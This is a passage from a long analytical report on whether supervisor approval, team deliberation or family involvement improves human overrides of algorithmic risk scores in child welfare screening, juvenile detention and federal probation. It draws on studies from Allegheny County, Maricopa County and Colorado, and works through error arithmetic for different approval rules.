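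Allegheny's history supports that doubt. Supervisors already reviewed screeners' recommendations before 2016, yet the gap was 10.9 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues also calculated the gap separately for each of 29 screeners who had worked both with and without the AFST. Several had large gaps before 2016, and the differences between screeners shrank afterwards. Some of that variation must be chance, because a screener needed only 20 referrals in each period to be included. Still, a common default seems to have made staff more consistent than supervisor review had.

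The most direct test comes from juvenile detention in Maricopa County, Arizona. Officers there score each young person the police bring in, and can override a score that is too low for detention. Since 28 April 2008, they have had to phone the supervisor on duty and justify the override before detaining the young person. *An Impact Evaluation of Three Strategies Created to Reduce Disproportionate Minority Contact* (Rodriguez and Eells, 2013) compared override detentions before and after this rule, controlling for offence, previous referrals, age and sex.

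From 2009, Latino youths were less likely than white youths to be detained despite a low score, but Black youths were still more likely. Rodriguez and Eells credit the supervisor-approval rule with reducing ethnic differences for Latino and Native American youths, but the higher odds for Native Americans had already disappeared by 2007, before the rule began. Overrides had also been falling since 2001, and the study had no comparison group. In September 2010 the county changed the scoring and raised the cut-off from 12 points to 15, which changed which cases counted as overrides. The study therefore cannot show that supervisors' approval caused the improvement for Latino youths, and it gives little reason to think it solved the problem for Black youths.

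One staff member estimated that supervisors agreed with officers 95 percent of the time. If that is right, refusals could not have changed the gap much. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white youths score below the cut-off, and officers ask to detain 30 of the Black youths and 20 of the white ones. With 95 percent approval, supervisors refuse two or three of the 50 requests. Even if every refusal were for a Black youth, the county would still detain at least 27 Black youths and 20 white ones. Requiring a supervisor's approval may also discourage officers from making weak requests, but the approval rate cannot be used to measure that effect because it only covers requests that officers made.

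Some of the bias may come from the reasons permitted for overrides. Maricopa's 2010 form lists "parent refused" and "parent unavailable" as grounds for an override. Rodriguez and Eells note that factors such as a parent's presence at a detention hearing may disproportionately affect poor minority youths. A supervisor could check every such override, confirm that no parent was available, and still approve a pattern that keeps more Black youths in detention. Correcting that pattern would require someone with the power to change the list or provide somewhere else for a child to stay.

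An agency can find out whether a reviewer corrects a bias only if it records both the first person's proposal and the reviewer's decision. The Allegheny comparisons use final decisions, so they cannot show whether supervisors narrowed or widened the gap in screeners' recommendations. With both records, the agency could compare people of different races who had the same score and the same default, counting upward and downward overrides separately. It would also need to compare offices, because looking at each county alone would not reveal a gap like the one in the two-county example.

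Equal override rates would not prove that the overrides were fair, since the score might leave out decisive facts more often for one group than for another. The agency would also have to record the reasons for overrides and check them against what happened later, preferably using an outcome that its own staff do not control. A child's removal is a poor test of bias if the same agency's investigators help to decide who is removed. Hospital treatment for an injury would be more independent, although it would miss most neglect. To separate the reviewer's effect from an existing trend, the agency could introduce the approval rule in randomly chosen offices first.

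## What does a second signature add?

An approval rule improves overrides if the second person stops more bad ones than good ones. A supervisor can do that without being a better judge than the officer who asks, as long as they form a separate view of the case. In US federal probation, a supervisor must approve every override, yet the approved overrides still made predictions worse. Nobody knows how the same officers' overrides would have done without the rule.

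### All must agree, or any one may act

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways for an organisation to decide which projects to accept. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each person in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, any one person can accept it. In a committee, it goes ahead if enough members agree. The harder it is to accept a project, the fewer bad projects the organisation takes on and the more good ones it turns away. If overrides are treated as projects, a rule that a supervisor must approve a screener's override creates a hierarchy of two people, while a rule that let either of them depart from the score alone would be a polyarchy.

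An override is warranted if the score was wrong and unwarranted if it was right. Suppose a reviewer overrides a wrong score with probability p and a right one with probability q. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must agree to override, these probabilities fall to p² and q². If either can override alone, they rise to 1 − (1 − p)² and 1 − (1 − q)². If a majority of three independent reviewers decides, they are 3p² − 2p³ and 3q² − 2q³.

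In an invented agency, the score is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. Each reviewer overrides 60 percent of the wrong scores and 20 percent of the right ones, so p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. The last column is the number of wrong scores that nobody corrected plus the number of right scores that somebody overrode.

| Who can override | Warranted overrides | Unwarranted overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
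| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One person | 120 | 160 | 240 |
| Two people who must agree | 72 | 32 | 160 |
| Either of two people | 168 | 288 | 320 |
| A majority of three | 130 | 83 | 154 |

One person acting alone is three times as likely to override a wrong score as a right one, but right scores outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so that person's overrides add 40 errors overall. Two independent reviewers are nine times as likely to agree on overriding a wrong score as a right one (probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04), so 69 percent of their joint overrides are warranted, compared with 43 percent of one person's.

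All of the improvement comes from the supervisor refusing overrides. The supervisor refuses 176 of the first person's 280 requests. Of those refused, 128 would have been mistakes and 48 would have corrected a wrong score. The first person also let 80 wrong scores stand, but the supervisor never sees those cases because the approval rule covers only requested overrides. A second reviewer who read them would catch 48 of the 80.

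More signatures do not always help. If three people all had to agree, the agency would make only 43 warranted overrides and 6 unwarranted ones, leaving 163 errors, slightly more than with two people. Sah and Stiglitz work out the best size for each arrangement and the best level of consensus for a committee, and show that both depend on the organisation's circumstances.

A majority vote of three reviewers does best in the table because it can make overrides that a single reviewer would miss as well as block bad ones. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Each reviewer here correctly judges 60 percent of the wrong scores and 80 percent of the right ones, so a majority correctly judges 65 and 90 percent. But if each reviewer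 caught only 40 percent of the wrong scores, a majority of three would catch 35 percent, and a larger panel would catch even fewer. A majority vote is therefore likely to miss a decisive fact that most reviewers would overlook, unless whoever notices it tells the others.

A majority also takes much more work. Under the approval rule, the first person reads 1,000 files and the supervisor reads 280 requests. A majority requires two people to read every file and a third to settle the 352 on which they disagree. That makes 2,352 readings instead of 1,280, and the extra work prevents about six errors.

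### Supervisors who sign whatever arrives

These figures depend on the second person judging independently. If the supervisor copies the first person half the time, the two make 96 warranted overrides and 96 unwarranted ones, which leaves the agency with 200 errors, the same as if nobody could override. That is fewer than the 240 errors left when one person can override alone, so the supervisor helps, but not enough to make overrides worth having.

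An independent supervisor in this example would approve 37 percent of requests. To reach the 95 percent approval rate that a staff member estimated for Maricopa County, a supervisor would have to copy the first person's decision in about 92 percent of cases, which would leave 234 errors.

But a high approval rate may also mean that officers ask only when they have a good case. Suppose that having to explain themselves makes officers drop half of their unwarranted requests and none of their warranted ones, and that the supervisor approves all the rest. The agency then makes 120 warranted overrides and 80 unwarranted ones. This leaves 160 errors, as many as with a fully independent supervisor, even though the supervisor refuses nothing. If the extra effort instead makes officers drop half of their warranted and half of their unwarranted requests, 220 errors remain.

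There is some evidence that added effort discourages overrides. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes interviews in which some call screeners were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with the AFST. The interviews do not show whether the disagreements these screeners gave up were mostly sound.

Supervisors can also repeat a mistake without meaning to copy anyone, because they often depend on the first person for the facts. In the invented hotline case, the supervisor learned of the partner's death from the screener. If the screener had misunderstood the teacher, both would have been wrong. A supervisor who calls the teacher or reads the original record can catch that error, but one who reads only the screener's summary mostly checks whether the reasoning sounds sensible.

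To keep people's judgments separate from the score, Allegheny County had screeners rate each report's risk and safety themselves, and the software locked those ratings once they had seen the score. A staff member asked for the lock to be removed, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). An agency could use the same method for override approvals by having supervisors record their own decision before they see the first person's, though this idea is untested. It would need to include some cases where nobody had requested an override, because otherwise supervisors could guess what the first person wanted. Those cases would also show how many warranted overrides the first person had missed.

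### When one error is worse than the other

Counting errors gives a needless investigation and a missed harm equal weight. If a missed harm is four times as bad, the best rule depends on the direction of the override. The next table shows the weighted error total for two groups of 1,000 reports, counting 4 for each missed harm and 1 for each needless investigation. The default is to close the report in one group, so overrides are upward, and to investigate in the other, so overrides are downward. The default is wrong for 200 reports in each group, and reviewers have the same p and q as before.

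| Who can override | Cost, upward overrides | Cost, downward overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | 200 |
| One person | 480 | 720 |
| Two people who must agree | 544 | 256 |
| Either of two people | 416 | 1,184 |
| A majority of three | 365 | 403 |

For upward overrides, requiring a supervisor's approval is worse than trusting one person. The supervisor prevents 128 needless investigations but also blocks 48 that would have protected a child. Each of those 48 counts as much as four needless investigations, so the harm is 192 against a benefit of 128. Letting either of two people order an investigation is better than both of these arrangements.

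For downward overrides, requiring a second signature reduces total harm from 720 to 256, because most of the requests it blocks would have left a child in danger. Allowing no downward overrides would reduce it further, to 200. That result depends on the default being right 80 percent of the time. If 500 of the 1,000 investigations were needless, total harm would be 500 with no overrides and 400 with a second signature.

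### What federal supervisors approved

The 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues covered 259,571 people whom federal officers assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode 27,480 of the scores, or 10.6 percent, and about 99 percent of the overrides raised the person's risk level.

The fall in accuracy was very uneven.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of changed levels |
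|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other grounds | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A second signature does not protect against a bad rule that both people apply correctly. Officers put 93 percent of the people with sex-offence overrides in the highest level, which left almost nothing to tell them apart. Judiciary policy recommended that level at the start of supervision, so a supervisor who approved it was usually confirming that the officer had followed the policy.

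The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of supervisors' judgment, and they also reduced accuracy, though by less. About 5,100 of them moved someone from the low level to low/moderate, the next level up. Of all the people whom a discretionary override placed at low/moderate, 7.6 percent were rearrested within two years. The rate was 7.4 percent for those who had started at low, and 20.6 percent for people whose own scores had put them at low/moderate. An officer and a supervisor had agreed that the people moved up from low were riskier than their scores indicated, but police arrested them about as often as the scores predicted.

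Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues doubt it, because the overall rearrest rate is 15.0 percent whether they sort people by original or changed level. But both figures count the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal however well supervision worked. Testing the effect of supervision would require comparing the arrests of people whose levels officers raised with those of similar people whose levels they left unchanged.

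Officers' written reasons are stronger evidence that supervisors were not checking closely. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the score already counts, such as criminal history, employment and friends. Officers based another 36 percent of discretionary overrides on sex offending, mental illness or violence, and should have filed these as policy overrides. In an earlier federal study, Cohen and colleagues found that officers gave policy reasons for 45 percent of 3,121 discretionary overrides. A supervisor with a list of the score's 15 items and the four policy grounds could have caught most of these problems without knowing anything about the person being scored.

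Some officers cited electronic monitoring or unpaid fines as reasons to raise a person's risk level. These add work to a case but do not clearly make a new crime more likely. A supervisor who manages workloads may have good reason to approve the request, because it gives the officer more time for the case. The person's record then shows a higher risk level, though perhaps neither the officer nor the supervisor believes it.

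Approval also did not achieve the policy's goal of keeping overrides rare. Developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10 percent of assessments, or perhaps only 2 or 3 percent, and the federal rate was above even the 10 percent limit.

Cohen and colleagues' study shows that a supervisor's approval was not enough to make overrides accurate, but it does not prove that approval was useless. The study analysed only the overrides that took effect. Supervisors may have refused many worse requests, and officers may have held back others they expected to be refused. The approval rule also applied throughout the federal system, so there was no comparison group of officers working without it.

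The judiciary later changed the policy on sex offences, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level. That change directly addresses the overrides that reduced accuracy most, and a third signature probably would not have done so.

Cohen and colleagues considered whether the federal system should forbid all overrides. They warn that officers might then score the questionnaire dishonestly to get the risk level they want. A strict approval rule could create the same temptation, unless someone also checks how officers fill in the questionnaire.

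### Allegheny's automatic screen-ins

Supervisors in Allegheny County departed from the score far more often. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that staff agreed with 61 percent of the AFST's "mandatory screen-ins" between December 2016 and November 2018 and did not follow the other 39 percent. Similarly, Cheng and Chouldechova report that staff investigated 63 percent of 1,494 such referrals up to July 2018. An earlier study, which the department cited in 2024, reported that supervisors overrode about a quarter.

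Federal officers, by contrast, lowered the level of only 33 of the roughly 22,000 people whose scores were in the highest band. The decisions and the consequences of a mistake are different, but so are the supervisors' jobs. An Allegheny supervisor decides every report and can close one whatever the screener recommends. A federal supervisor rules on overrides that officers request, and so has almost no reductions to approve if officers almost never ask to lower a high score.

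The 61 percent does not measure good judgment, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment and did not try to assess whether supervisors were right. It also combines cases in which the supervisor agreed with the screener and cases in which the supervisor overruled the screener, so it does not measure how much the second person added.

Cheng and Chouldechova checked whether supervisors' decisions on mandatory screen-ins varied with the experience of the screener who made the recommendation, and found no conclusive evidence that they did. If supervisors were deferring mainly to senior colleagues, a difference would probably have appeared. But there would also be no difference if supervisors signed every recommendation without reading it.

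The county changed its approval process when it introduced the AFST score. Until August 2016, screeners collected information and supervisors decided, although screeners often gave an opinion. After that, screeners had to make a formal recommendation, which the supervisor approved or changed. Hornby Zeller Associates list "Increase the number of people making call-screening decisions" among the county's goals. Simple comparisons of the years before and after the AFST therefore measure the combined effect of the score and of giving screeners a larger part in the decision.

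Hornby Zeller Associates also asked screeners what they did when a score looked wrong. Nine of the 18 respondents said they told a supervisor, while three said they went back to the records. Some of the nine may have done both. But if a screener reports a doubt without checking the original records, and the supervisor assumes the screener has checked them, two people have handled the case without either opening those records. Staff had used the records to help make up for the AFST's software fault.

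### What supervisors know

Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of showing supervisors a score, not the effect of requiring their approval. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For a random selection of referrals, supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to go into foster care or receive services, and little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

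Reports may have fallen partly because children were living away from home. Still, the trial suggests that a supervisor with better information can direct help more accurately. An agency that wants its approval rule to be more useful might start by giving approvers better information.

The other study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), is less encouraging. Vaithianathan also led the development of the AFST. The study examined a large county in the western United States where a supervisor leads each screening session, with up to three caseworkers. From December 2021, supervisors could see a score from 1 to 20, but a technical limit in the county's software restricted it to morning sessions. The county set no default and told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information.

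Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and did not increase investigations of high-risk ones. The effects faded even as supervisors consulted the score more often. Supervisors may have already learned from the score, or they may have looked at it without changing their minds.

These estimates are shaky. The abstract describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the score was introduced, but the paper's discussion of limitations says unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. After the score was introduced, staff investigated 48 percent of morning reports and 37 percent of afternoon ones, although the average score was the same. That gap is in the opposite direction from the reported reduction, so the result depends heavily on how well the statistical adjustments account for other differences between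 the sessions.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the score was better than the sessions' decisions at predicting which children a court would remove within two years. The comparison is not quite fair, because state law told staff to judge the current allegation, which the score leaves out. The researchers suggest that the county could make investigation the default for high scores and require a written reason to override that default. Allegheny's experience suggests that supervisors might still close many of those reports.

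The county's routine might make it possible to test what extra people add. When a session runs out of time, the lead supervisor decides the remaining reports alone if the day is busy, but another session can take them on quieter days. Haim and Vaithianathan did not compare the two sets of decisions, and a fair comparison would have to account for other differences between busy and quiet days.

### Approval only for lowering the risk

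Some agencies require approval for overrides in one direction only, or make it harder to get in one direction than the other. Allegheny's first protocol required a supervisor's override to close a high-scoring report but set no default for low scores. Orange County's probation department normally requires a unit supervisor's approval to lower a young person's level. Maricopa County checks the harsher decision instead, requiring officers to call a supervisor before they detain a young person whose score is too low for detention.

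The invented example supports a one-way rule, under which one person can raise the risk but two must agree to lower it. The total weighted harm for both groups of reports is then 736 (480 + 256), compared with 800 if changes in both directions need approval, 1,200 if neither does, and 1,264 if only raising the risk does. This ranking depends on treating a missed harm as four times as bad as a needless intervention. Someone who thinks that needlessly locking up a child is four times as bad as missing an offence would reverse the ranking and choose Maricopa's rule.

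The example also assumes that people are as willing to lower a risk level as to raise one. Fear of blame makes them less willing to lower it, and the supervisor may share that fear. If the fear halved each reviewer's two rates for downward overrides, to 0.3 and 0.1, two reviewers who had to agree would prevent only 18 of the 200 needless investigations, and the rule would come close to a ban on downward overrides.

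In federal probation, requiring approval only for overrides that lower the risk level would remove the check from the 99 percent that raise it. Those upward overrides account for nearly all of the lost accuracy, and only about 250 overrides lowered the level. Downward overrides may be unsound too. Cohen and colleagues report that in Guay and Parent's study, where overrides also reduced accuracy, 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level.

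A one-way rule can also keep people at a high level long after the reason for it has gone, because one officer can raise the level but two people must agree to lower it. A time limit might help. One worker could raise a level immediately after an alarming call, but the increase would lapse after a few weeks unless a second person read the file and agreed to keep it.

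## What changes when a team decides?

A supervisor usually sees a case after a colleague has formed a view of it, whereas a team looks at the evidence together before anyone decides. Discussion might bring out facts and objections that an approval rule would miss. In the two randomised trials with child protection teams in Colorado, researchers gave some teams a risk score and withheld it from others. The results show the effect of giving a team a score, but the trials did not compare teams with individuals.

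### A morning meeting in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills describe the teams in a large, unnamed Colorado county. State law requires small teams to decide which reports to investigate. A hotline worker writes down what the caller says, and most reports then wait for a meeting on the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each morning. Each has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170. The members change from day to day.

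One member looks up records while another types the main points into a shared document. The team goes through the allegation, the family's history with the agency, criminal records and anything staff remember from past investigations. After someone reads the caller's account aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looks up the score. The team then talks until everyone agrees. Teams investigate about 30 percent of reports and close the rest, though they may offer a family voluntary help or pass the report to the police.

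Like the AFST, the score uses a scale from 1 to 20 to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The chance of removal is 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20. The score relies mostly on the household's past contact with the agency and leaves out the new allegation.

The county attaches no default to any score, so a team that closes a report with a score of 20 is not strictly overriding anything. Everyone on the team must agree to a decision, whether it follows the score or departs from it. Under an approval rule, the default stands if the worker and the supervisor disagree, but a Colorado team has no default and must keep talking until everyone agrees.

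### What the score added

Grimon and Mills's trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The team could see a risk score for about half the children. The trial randomised by household, so siblings were normally in the same group and stayed in it if someone reported the family again. Where teams could see a score, they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of cases, and they may have looked at it in others without writing it down.

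Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's staff. Children in the score group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not firm. The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* gave a reduction of 29 percent, but covered only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year.

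An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. The proportion of children with extremely high values fell from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index or the comparison of extreme cases. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that families had simply become afraid to seek care.

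Teams with the score did not investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every 100 reported children are in danger and a team investigates 30. If the team finds five of the ten rather than three, it leaves five in danger among the 70 it closes rather than seven. Random assignment made the two groups of children alike at the start, so fewer hospital visits among the closed cases suggest that teams with the score had investigated more of the children who needed it.

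Grimon and Mills found this, although the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the other group. The investigators normally did not see the score.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, did worse on the hospital index than other children. With the score, the estimated gaps were 55 to 82 percent smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant.

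In the main estimate, among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. For teams with the score, the gap was about 2 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The version of the test that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance did not give a statistically significant result.

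### Would a default have done better?

Grimon and Mills examined whether investigating high-scoring reports by default, as Allegheny County does, would have helped in Colorado. They looked at children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams had closed. When teams had no score, these children were later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average on the hospital index, so a rule forcing an investigation might have protected some of them. When teams had the score, the figure was only about 0.1, apparently because the teams had already found most of the children the rule would have caught.

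This suggests that these teams don't need a default, but the estimate depends on a small group at a single score. The improvement was again significant only at the 10 percent level. The result also may not apply to a hotline where one screener and one supervisor decide.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored staff decisions and investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. To favour the score, they assumed that no child would suffer if the county dropped an investigation that staff had chosen. Even so, the estimated result was no better than that of teams with the score, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Under this rule, the county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. The rule would have been illegal too, because state law requires some investigations whatever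 the family's history and forbids others when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

### What the notes suggest

Teams could already look up nearly everything the score used. Its benefit may have come from summarising a family's history, which left the team more time to think about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this in the teams' notes.

The researchers counted words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Without the score, the notes on 59 percent of children included at least one family word, and the notes on 65 percent included at least one time word. Each figure was about 4 percentage points higher with the score. The teams may have been asking who now looked after the child and whether anything had changed since the agency's last visit. The answer to either question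 could reveal a decisive fact that the score leaves out.

These are small changes in what one person typed. When the researchers used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen a score, the AUC was only about 0.55. Word counts also cannot show that a change in conversation led to a better decision.

The benefit appeared mainly in difficult cases. The hospital index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for children whose notes included a question mark or a word such as "unclear", who were about half of the total, and did not change for the rest. Children in the uncertain cases also had more hospital visits to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent.

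### What teams said about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings, which show more than notes can. The meetings took place in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar score. The teams discussed 207 reports, but only some teams had access to the score.

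The teams that used the score looked it up after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view. If the score matched that view, they moved on, and the researchers never saw a team question such a score. Staff ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another thought such scores "useless". The screen also displayed the percentage of children placed in foster care at each score, which would have given the middle numbers a meaning, but nobody discussed it.

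Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores. When they disagreed with one of these scores, they usually explained why it was wrong. Some of their reasons were facts the score could not have included. In one case, a child had just been injured in a fight with her mother. In another, the score apparently reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight, while the new report was about a step-parent.

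Other explanations were guesses, because staff did not understand the formula. They thought, for example, that it was especially sensitive to alcohol abuse. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. A team that wrongly attributes a high score to an arrest it already knows about may dismiss the score as adding nothing new. Staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials.

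Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. One team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a member argued that they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. Another team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency was already looking into an earlier report about the child. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling the earlier report and proposed combining the two.

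Both changes were towards investigation, and no team dropped an investigation because of a low score. Fear of missing a harm could explain this, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

A team that questions only the scores it disagrees with has a weakness, even if its objections are good. If a faulty score happened to support a Douglas County team's own mistake, the team would have had no reason to check the original records, as Allegheny's staff could.

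### Why the larger trial found less

These meetings were part of a larger trial, which Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. All three also co-wrote the transcript study. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that the score slightly shortened discussions, but the trial was too imprecise to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

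Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers assigned the score. In Douglas County they randomised teams by day rather than randomising families, so a family reported again could come before a team with the score even if its first team had not had it. If half of the meetings had the score, then by their third report three-quarters of the families who started without it would have met a team that had it. The two groups would have had much the same treatment, and any difference between the children would be hard to see. Covid also disrupted the trial.

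The score may also have worked differently in the two counties. Douglas County's teams saw it after reaching an initial view, and mostly defended that view. Teams in the other county saw it after hearing the allegation but before their main discussion, when it could still influence what they talked about. Staff there also knew what information the score used and had more reason to ask what it left out. Neither trial varied the timing or the training, so these explanations are untested.

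The trials agree more than their headline results suggest. Teams in neither county simply followed the score. Grimon and Mills detected a benefit because they could measure whether teams chose the right families, even though the number of investigations stayed the same. Eiermann and colleagues counted decisions that changed after a team saw the score, so they would have missed cases where the score led a team to a better first decision.

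### Groups compared with individuals

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave people an AI model's recommendations and asked them to predict, alone or in groups, whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they rejected a wrong recommendation, and their decisions were fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy across sets of defendants.

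If groups override scores less often, they will make fewer of the unsound overrides common among individuals, but also fewer good ones. The participants had only the recorded facts about each defendant. A child protection team may also know something from a past investigation, which gives it a better reason to disagree. That may be why the Douglas County teams were much more willing to dismiss a score.

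The makeup of a group may matter as much as its size. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), by Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson, examined felony trials in Florida. When the jury pool was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. Five colleagues with the same training and background may therefore correct each other's prejudices less than two people whose training and backgrounds differ.

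Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals, because the law required teams. They compared teams of different sizes, most with four to six members. The score did not reduce harm detectably more when teams were larger, but some gaps between groups of children narrowed more. The county did not assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

A score may help without a team, as Baron and colleagues found in a trial with supervisors in Northampton County. But Grimon and Mills's trial measured different outcomes in a different place, so the two trials cannot show whether scores work better with or without a team.

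### How group judgment fails

A team that always follows its most senior member is only as accurate as that person, and may be just as cautious. At the Allegheny hotline, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were far more likely than newer ones to investigate reports with the same score and similar features. Newer workers' decisions were closer to the score. If newer workers deferred to a senior colleague, the team would investigate more families than they would have alone. The study does not show which group was right.

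Nobody has measured how often Colorado's teams defer in this way. Eiermann and colleagues could tell speakers apart within a meeting, partly by their clothes, but could not follow the same person from one meeting to the next, so their transcripts cannot show whether certain people usually got their way. Requiring everyone to agree does not prevent deference, because a junior member can agree just to end the discussion.

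Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the facts, 83 percent of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided up the facts so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of groups did. Together the students still had all the facts, but they spent too little time on those that only one of them knew.

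This is a serious danger for overrides, because only one person may well know a decisive fact that the score leaves out. Colorado's teams reduce the danger by reading the allegation aloud and writing in a shared document. But if a member remembers from an earlier case that a grandmother lives next door, the others will learn it only if that member speaks up. Because the team works from the hotline worker's written account, it also may not notice if the account omits something the caller said.

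Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied about 500 mock juries of six people. Juries whose members had individually favoured severe punishment usually settled on something more severe than their typical member had wanted, while those whose members had favoured mild punishment usually settled on something milder. People who share a view become surer of it when they hear several others give reasons for it.

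A screening team whose members are all a little worried about a family might therefore talk themselves into an investigation that few of them would have ordered alone. A team that begins by doubting the caller might close the report too readily. Grimon and Mills's county investigated 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally, but this lower rate may reflect local law and the kinds of report the county receives more than the effect of discussion.

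One remedy, as with supervisors, is to have members write down their own decision before anyone speaks, along with any fact they think the others may not know. The most junior member could then speak first. Another is to have someone argue the other side. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave this role to a language model and found some evidence that groups made better use of an AI recommendation when the model argued against it. That would suit a group that trusts a score too much, but the Douglas County teams trusted theirs too little and might have gained more from someone who had to defend it.

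### Time and cost

Eiermann and colleagues found that a report in Douglas County took about 12 minutes on average, ranging from 1 to 40. At that pace, a five-person team uses an hour of staff time per report, while a screener and a supervisor who each spent 12 minutes would use 24 minutes. The county Grimon and Mills studied received 8,309 reports in 17 months, or about 490 a month. If a team handled all of them, the extra 36 minutes per report would come to about 290 hours a month, nearly the working time of two full-time employees who could otherwise be visiting families.

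The Douglas County teams spent most of their meeting time reading. They averaged 3 minutes on past records and 4.5 minutes on the new report, but less than 3 minutes on their initial deliberations. If one member did all the reading beforehand and the team met only to deliberate, the combined staff time would fall from about an hour to half an hour. But the others would then depend on that person's summary, as a supervisor does who never opens the file. Reading together gives four other people a chance to notice a mistake.

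An agency could also save time by sending only the difficult reports to a team. The Colorado results give this some support, because the score helped mainly when the notes showed uncertainty. But one worker would have to decide which reports were difficult, and a worker who was confidently wrong would not ask for a meeting.

Team decisions can also cause delays. A report that arrives on Friday evening may not reach a team until Monday. The county that Grimon and Mills studied deals with this by letting hotline staff send emergencies straight to an investigator, so individuals still make some urgent decisions there.

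The score itself cost much less, about $280,000 over two years according to Grimon and Mills. They estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the most harmed 1 percent and saved $1.25 million, at $62,500 in public spending per maltreated child. The estimate is rough because it counts each of those children as a case of maltreatment prevented, and many may already have been maltreated. Even a quarter of the savings would cover the cost. But this is the return on giving teams a score, and nobody has made a similar calculation for replacing one worker with a team.

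A fair test would randomly assign reports to either a team or a worker and supervisor, give both the same score and records, and compare what happened to the children. Colorado law prevents this, but an agency there could have each team member record a private decision before the discussion. Comparing those decisions with the team's would show how often discussion changed the outcome, whose view usually prevailed, and whether the facts that changed people's minds had been known to only one member.

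## Should families, defendants and their lawyers be able to see and challenge an override?

The supervisors and team members who approve overrides nearly always work for the agency that uses the score. Parents and defendants have more to lose from a wrong score, and they often know facts that the agency does not. In *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"*, the article with the ten-babies example, Beth Coulthard, John Mallett and Brian Taylor of Ulster University argue for bringing them into the decision. They treat a risk score as evidence and say that discretion over it "should not be the preserve of one practitioner or professional body".

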